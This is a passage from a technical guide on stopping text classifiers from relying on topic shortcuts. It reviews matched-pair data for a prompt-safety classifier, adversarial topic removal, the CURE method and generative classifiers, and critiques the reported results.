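The evidence for the pairs is weak because the developers report their own results and did not train a version without the pairs. On seven English benchmarks, their smaller model reached an average F1 of 90.9, against 87.0 for the best of the other open models they tested. It flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of unsafe ones. For the larger model, the report gives two inconsistent sets of error rates. However, the models also differed in their underlying language model and in the amount and kind of training data. The developers had used the training portions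 of several benchmarks as source material, which may have helped their model there.

None of the seven benchmarks is a set of matched pairs, so the scores don't show how often the classifier labels both texts in a pair correctly. The safe prompts in XSTest, which showed that Wang and colleagues' probes relied on trigger words, would be a closer test. But XSTest isn't among the seven, and the developers had used its prompts to build their training data. A fairer experiment would compare the classifier with one trained on the same number of harmless texts that didn't match the harmful ones.

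#### New cues in generated text

Generated text can introduce a new shortcut in place of topic. Language models tend to write clean, uniform prose, so if only one class contains generated text, a classifier can learn to recognize that style instead of the intended property. Any other alteration made to only one class can create the same problem. When the developers disguised prompts with role-play or unusual encodings, they did so in both classes.

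The nine legitimate purposes may be another cue. If every harmless text about a poison has a historical or legal purpose, the classifier could learn to associate words such as "statute" with safe requests. Adding educational and research pretexts to both classes should weaken this cue, but the report includes no test for it.

The developers did detect a shortcut caused by translation. An early version of the data included translations of only the harmful prompts, and the resulting classifier rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. They then translated both halves of each pair, which helped only partly. In their multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 22.1% of safe English prompts and 22.5% of safe Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts, but 62.7% of safe prompts in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indic languages.

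The developers attribute this to a shortage of harmful examples in those two groups of languages. The cause remains unclear, though, because their own figures don't support this explanation very well. Harmful prompts make up an even smaller share of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data.

Someone who writes pairs can check for new cues by training a simple classifier on only length, punctuation and stock phrases. It should do no better than chance on held-out pairs. It is also worth keeping the original documents in the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* recounts that Kaushik and colleagues edited documents just enough to change their labels, and that classifiers trained on only the edited versions failed on the originals.

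### Training a model to discard topic

Matched examples are very hard to write for some tasks, such as identifying a writer's native language from their English, because nobody can easily rewrite an essay as if its author had grown up speaking another language. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar and colleagues worked on this task and changed the training procedure instead of the documents.

One study used about 260,000 Reddit posts, with equal numbers from speakers of ten languages. All the training posts came from forums about Europe. A standard classifier correctly identified the writer's language for 52.5% of other posts from those forums, but for only 25.7% of posts from unrelated forums. Random guessing would score 10%. The words most strongly linked to each language were almost all geographical, such as "Sweden" and "Stockholm" for Swedish. When the researchers masked the top 20 in the test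 posts, accuracy on the European forums fell to 32.8%. The classifier relied on these words even though the classes were equal in size.

#### The method step by step

1. For each word and each language, compute a log-odds score, *s*, which measures how over-represented the word is in posts by speakers of that language. A statistical correction keeps rare words from getting extreme scores.
2. Convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). Rescale the numbers so that they add up to one over the vocabulary of each language.
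3. For each language, multiply the numbers for all the words in a document. Rescale the products so that they add up to one. The result is the document's estimated topic, such as 70% Sweden, 20% Finland and 10% everything else.
4. Train an encoder, which turns a document into an internal representation, together with a classifier that predicts the native language from it.
5. Freeze the encoder and train a second network, called the adversary, to predict the estimated topic from the representation.
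6. Freeze the adversary. Train the encoder and classifier to minimize the sum of two penalties: one for predicting the wrong native language, and one for any departure of the adversary's output from an even spread over the topics.
7. Return to step 5 with a new adversary and repeat. From then on, step 6 uses an adversary picked at random from all those trained so far.

The last step solves a problem that arose with a single adversary. After step 6, the adversary did no better than chance at predicting the topic, but with a little more training it became accurate, because the encoder had kept the topic information in a different form. This is a good reason to check any such model with a newly trained probe rather than the adversary from its own training.

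#### Results on essays and Reddit posts

Kumar and colleagues also used essays written in English by applicants to American universities. The applicants had eleven native languages among them, and the essays answered eight questions. The researchers left out each question in turn and tested the classifier on essays answering it, which amounts to a topic-disjoint test. The table compares their method with several alternatives, including one that uses LDA topics in place of the log-odds estimate and another, gradient reversal, that trains the encoder and adversary at the same time with opposing objectives.

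| Method | Essays, familiar questions | Essays, new question | Reddit, European forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Alternating adversaries, log-odds topics | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |
| Alternating adversaries, LDA topics | 59.1% | 50.1% | 46.2% | 21.9% |
| Gradient reversal, log-odds topics | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
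| Hand-chosen style features only | 55.3% | 50.9% | 21.2% | 18.5% |

On the essays, the method raised accuracy by 2.1 points on new questions and barely lowered it on familiar ones. The standard classifier's accuracy had dropped only 3.7 points on new questions, so there was little room for improvement. On Reddit, where the drop was much larger, the method lowered accuracy on both kinds of forum.

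Adversarial training did reduce the model's reliance on the geographical words. Masking the top 20 words for each language lowered accuracy on the European forums by 19.7 points for the standard classifier and 10.1 for the adversarial one. But those words were probably useful on the other forums too. Masking them there lowered the standard classifier's accuracy by 4.7 points, presumably because people mention their own country wherever they write. The other forums are therefore a poor substitute for conflicting documents, such as posts by Swedish speakers about Poland. The researchers quote one such post, which only the adversarial model labeled correctly, but don't report accuracy on these posts as a group.

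The adversarial model still used topic to some extent. The words that received the most attention were all function words such as "the" and "of", which suggested that the model had learned style. But a second attribution method, which measures how strongly each word affects the output, ranked "Greece", "Romania" and "France" among the most influential words.

#### When topic and class are strongly linked

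The log-odds estimate picks out whatever words predict the label, whether they reflect topic or are legitimate evidence. When the task is to identify a writer's native language, these are mostly place names. In a collection of abusive posts, they could be insults, and the same procedure would train the model to ignore the best evidence. Someone should read the top words before using them, and topic labels from another source are safer.

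A strong link between topic and class also limits how accurate a model can be on its training data if its answers are independent of topic. Such a model must label the same share of each topic's documents positive. In the class-balanced corpus, 80% of politics documents and 20% of sport documents are positive. If the model labels 50% of each topic positive, it gets at least 30% of the documents on each topic wrong, and no other share gives a lower average error. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 70%, even if the right label is obvious from the text.

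Training the adversary with the independence weights avoids this conflict, because under those weights even a perfect classifier's answers are independent of topic. The weights require at least a few documents for every combination of topic and class, so adversarial training can't make up for missing conflicting examples.

#### Separating concepts from other content

In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to keep useful information and remove the rest. They call their method unsupervised, but it needs a concept label for every training text. GPT-4o, rather than people, assigned these labels.

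The method uses a pretrained language model and leaves it unchanged. A concept classifier learns to predict each text's concept from the model's representation. An extractor network then alters the representation until the concept classifier does no better than chance. A reversal network learns to rebuild the original representation from the altered one, and training penalizes the extractor if this fails. A final network combines the original and altered representations, with a setting that controls how much of the concept remains.

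The researchers tested this on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. They trained the classifiers on reviews containing the concepts that best predicted the label. One test set had the same association between concepts and labels as the training data. The other contained different concepts, each with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

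| Reviews and model | Skewed test, standard | Skewed test, CURE | Balanced test, standard | Balanced test, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 84.0% | 85.5% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| IMDB, MPNet | 87.3% | 88.8% | 79.3% | 81.5% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 88.5% | 89.7% | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Yelp, DistilBERT | 94.8% | 95.3% | 89.8% | 92.0% |
| Yelp, MPNet | 92.8% | 95.0% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 93.8% | 94.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |

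Accuracy rose on both tests for every model, which looks better than the results on Reddit. However, the method can weaken or strengthen a concept's influence, and in one experiment the researchers tuned it in opposite directions for the two tests. It is unclear whether the same trained model produced both columns of results. The extra network layers may also account for part of the gain. The balanced test used different concepts, so it doesn't measure accuracy on conflicting documents about the concepts in the training data.

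Protecting the other content seems to matter. Without the reversal network, RoBERTa's accuracy on the balanced Yelp test fell from 91.5% to 79.8%, well below that of the standard classifier. But if the reversal network could rebuild the original representation perfectly, the concept would still be recoverable. Kocak and colleagues argue that removing the concept and preserving the other content are compatible aims because both penalties settle down during training. Training a new concept classifier on the altered representations would test more directly whether the concept is still recoverable. Kocak and colleagues did not compare their method with that of Kumar and colleagues, so the two sets of results can't establish which works better.

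### Choosing a generative classifier

Most text classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they learn the probability of a label given the text, P(label | text). A generative classifier learns the probability of the text given each label, P(text | label), and uses Bayes' rule to choose a label. With a language model, this involves placing a marker for the label before the text. The classifier then computes how probable the whole text is after each marker:

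log P(text | label) = Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words, label).

If both labels are equally common, it chooses the one that makes the text more probable.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that using generative classifiers makes shortcuts less harmful. Once a discriminative model can label most training examples correctly with a shortcut, those examples produce almost no error, so the model learns little else from them. A generative model has to predict every word, so it keeps learning from all the examples.

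Their only test on text used Civil Comments, where the cue is whether a comment mentions an identity, not the comment's topic. They trained every model from scratch.

| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminative | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Discriminative, classes balanced | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Same network as the generative one, trained to predict the label | 91.4% | 35.7% |
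| Same network, trained to predict the text and then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |

The generative classifier had the best worst-group accuracy but lost more than 10 points of overall accuracy. Its text version does not account for how rare toxic comments are, and this omission alone favors the toxic class. The class-balanced classifier is therefore the fairest comparison, and the generative classifier's gain over it is only 3.3 points.

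*Generative vs Discriminative* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from Amazon, reports the opposite result. On Civil Comments, its generative GPT-2 models had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size, and the smallest scored zero. Models that read the text before predicting the label did much better than the purely generative ones, reaching 52.9% and 54.0% at the two larger sizes. Li and colleagues had found that such models did far worse than a purely generative classifier.

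In a second experiment, Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences from film reviews in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most skewed training set, 90% of the positive sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were Shakespearean, while the test sentences had random styles. Worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and almost zero for the generative model. Style affects the wording of a whole text, so it resembles topic more closely than an identity term does, but the evidence about topic is indirect.

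#### Why the results differ

The two groups of researchers compared different models and chose their final versions differently.

| | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models for text | Llama-style generative models with up to 42 million parameters, against an encoder with 67 million and a matched network | GPT-2 against BERT at several sizes |
| Training settings for text | Several combinations tried | One learning rate and one random seed |
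| Final version chosen by | Accuracy averaged equally over the classes | F1 weighted by class size |
| Models for artificial data | Linear discriminant analysis against logistic regression | Two small neural networks of similar size |
| Irrelevant features in artificial data | About 1,000 | 2 to 64 |

Weighting F1 by class size favors the non-toxic majority, which could lead to a model that does badly on toxic comments. The single learning rate is typical for adapting a pretrained model and may not suit models trained from scratch. However, the same conditions applied to the discriminative models in the study.

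The artificial data were meant to isolate the effect of the training objective. Kasa and colleagues object that linear discriminant analysis has an unfair advantage, because it fits its parameters with an exact formula and assumes bell-shaped data like those in the experiment. Their own generative network did worse than the discriminative one, and its accuracy fell almost to chance as they added irrelevant features. This may be because it modeled the data badly rather than because generative training favors shortcuts.

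Generative classifiers don't always have this advantage. When Li and colleagues made the legitimate feature less reliable, their generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one, both overall and in the worst group. Two perfectly fitted models would give the same answers, because Bayes' rule converts P(text | label) into P(label | text). Any difference comes from limited data and imperfect models, so it can favor either kind of model.

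An imperfect generative model may handle topic especially badly. If it treats every topical word as separate evidence, many weak cues can together outweigh an insult, as in the earlier example of the 20 football words. A good language model would infer the topic from the first few words and give the rest much less weight, but neither study tested this. For now, there is little reason to choose a generative classifier specifically to avoid a topic shortcut.

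### Which remedy to try first

None of these experiments compares the remedies with one another, so the following order for trying them is a judgment, though the evidence seems to favor it.

Developers should try matched documents before the training methods wherever someone can write or collect them. The direct evidence that matched documents improve accuracy is no better than the evidence for the training methods, but they supply examples that contradict the shortcut, cover subtopics that nobody has listed, and can also serve as a test. Anyone can read them and check whether the topic stayed the same. A developer with limited time should first write pairs for the topics with the largest gap between aligned and conflicting documents, and set some of the pairs aside for testing.

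Adversarial training or a method like CURE is worth trying when the topics are known, but some combinations of topic and class have too few documents for joint balancing and writing more is impractical. Either method needs a standard classifier as a control, because on Reddit the adversarial model did worse than the standard one on both tests. If accuracy on conflicting documents doesn't rise, the extra complexity isn't justified.

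If there are no conflicting examples and nobody can produce them reliably, neither training nor testing can settle how the classifier will handle such documents. The safest course is then for the classifier to abstain on the affected topics and pass those documents to a person. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends human review when the model is uncertain. But a model that relies on a shortcut may be very confident, as the HaloGuard model was about the Chinese sentence on the weather, so documents are better selected for review by topic than by the model's confidence. The reviewers' labels will gradually supply the missing conflicting examples, if any exist, and the developer can then return to balancing or pairing.
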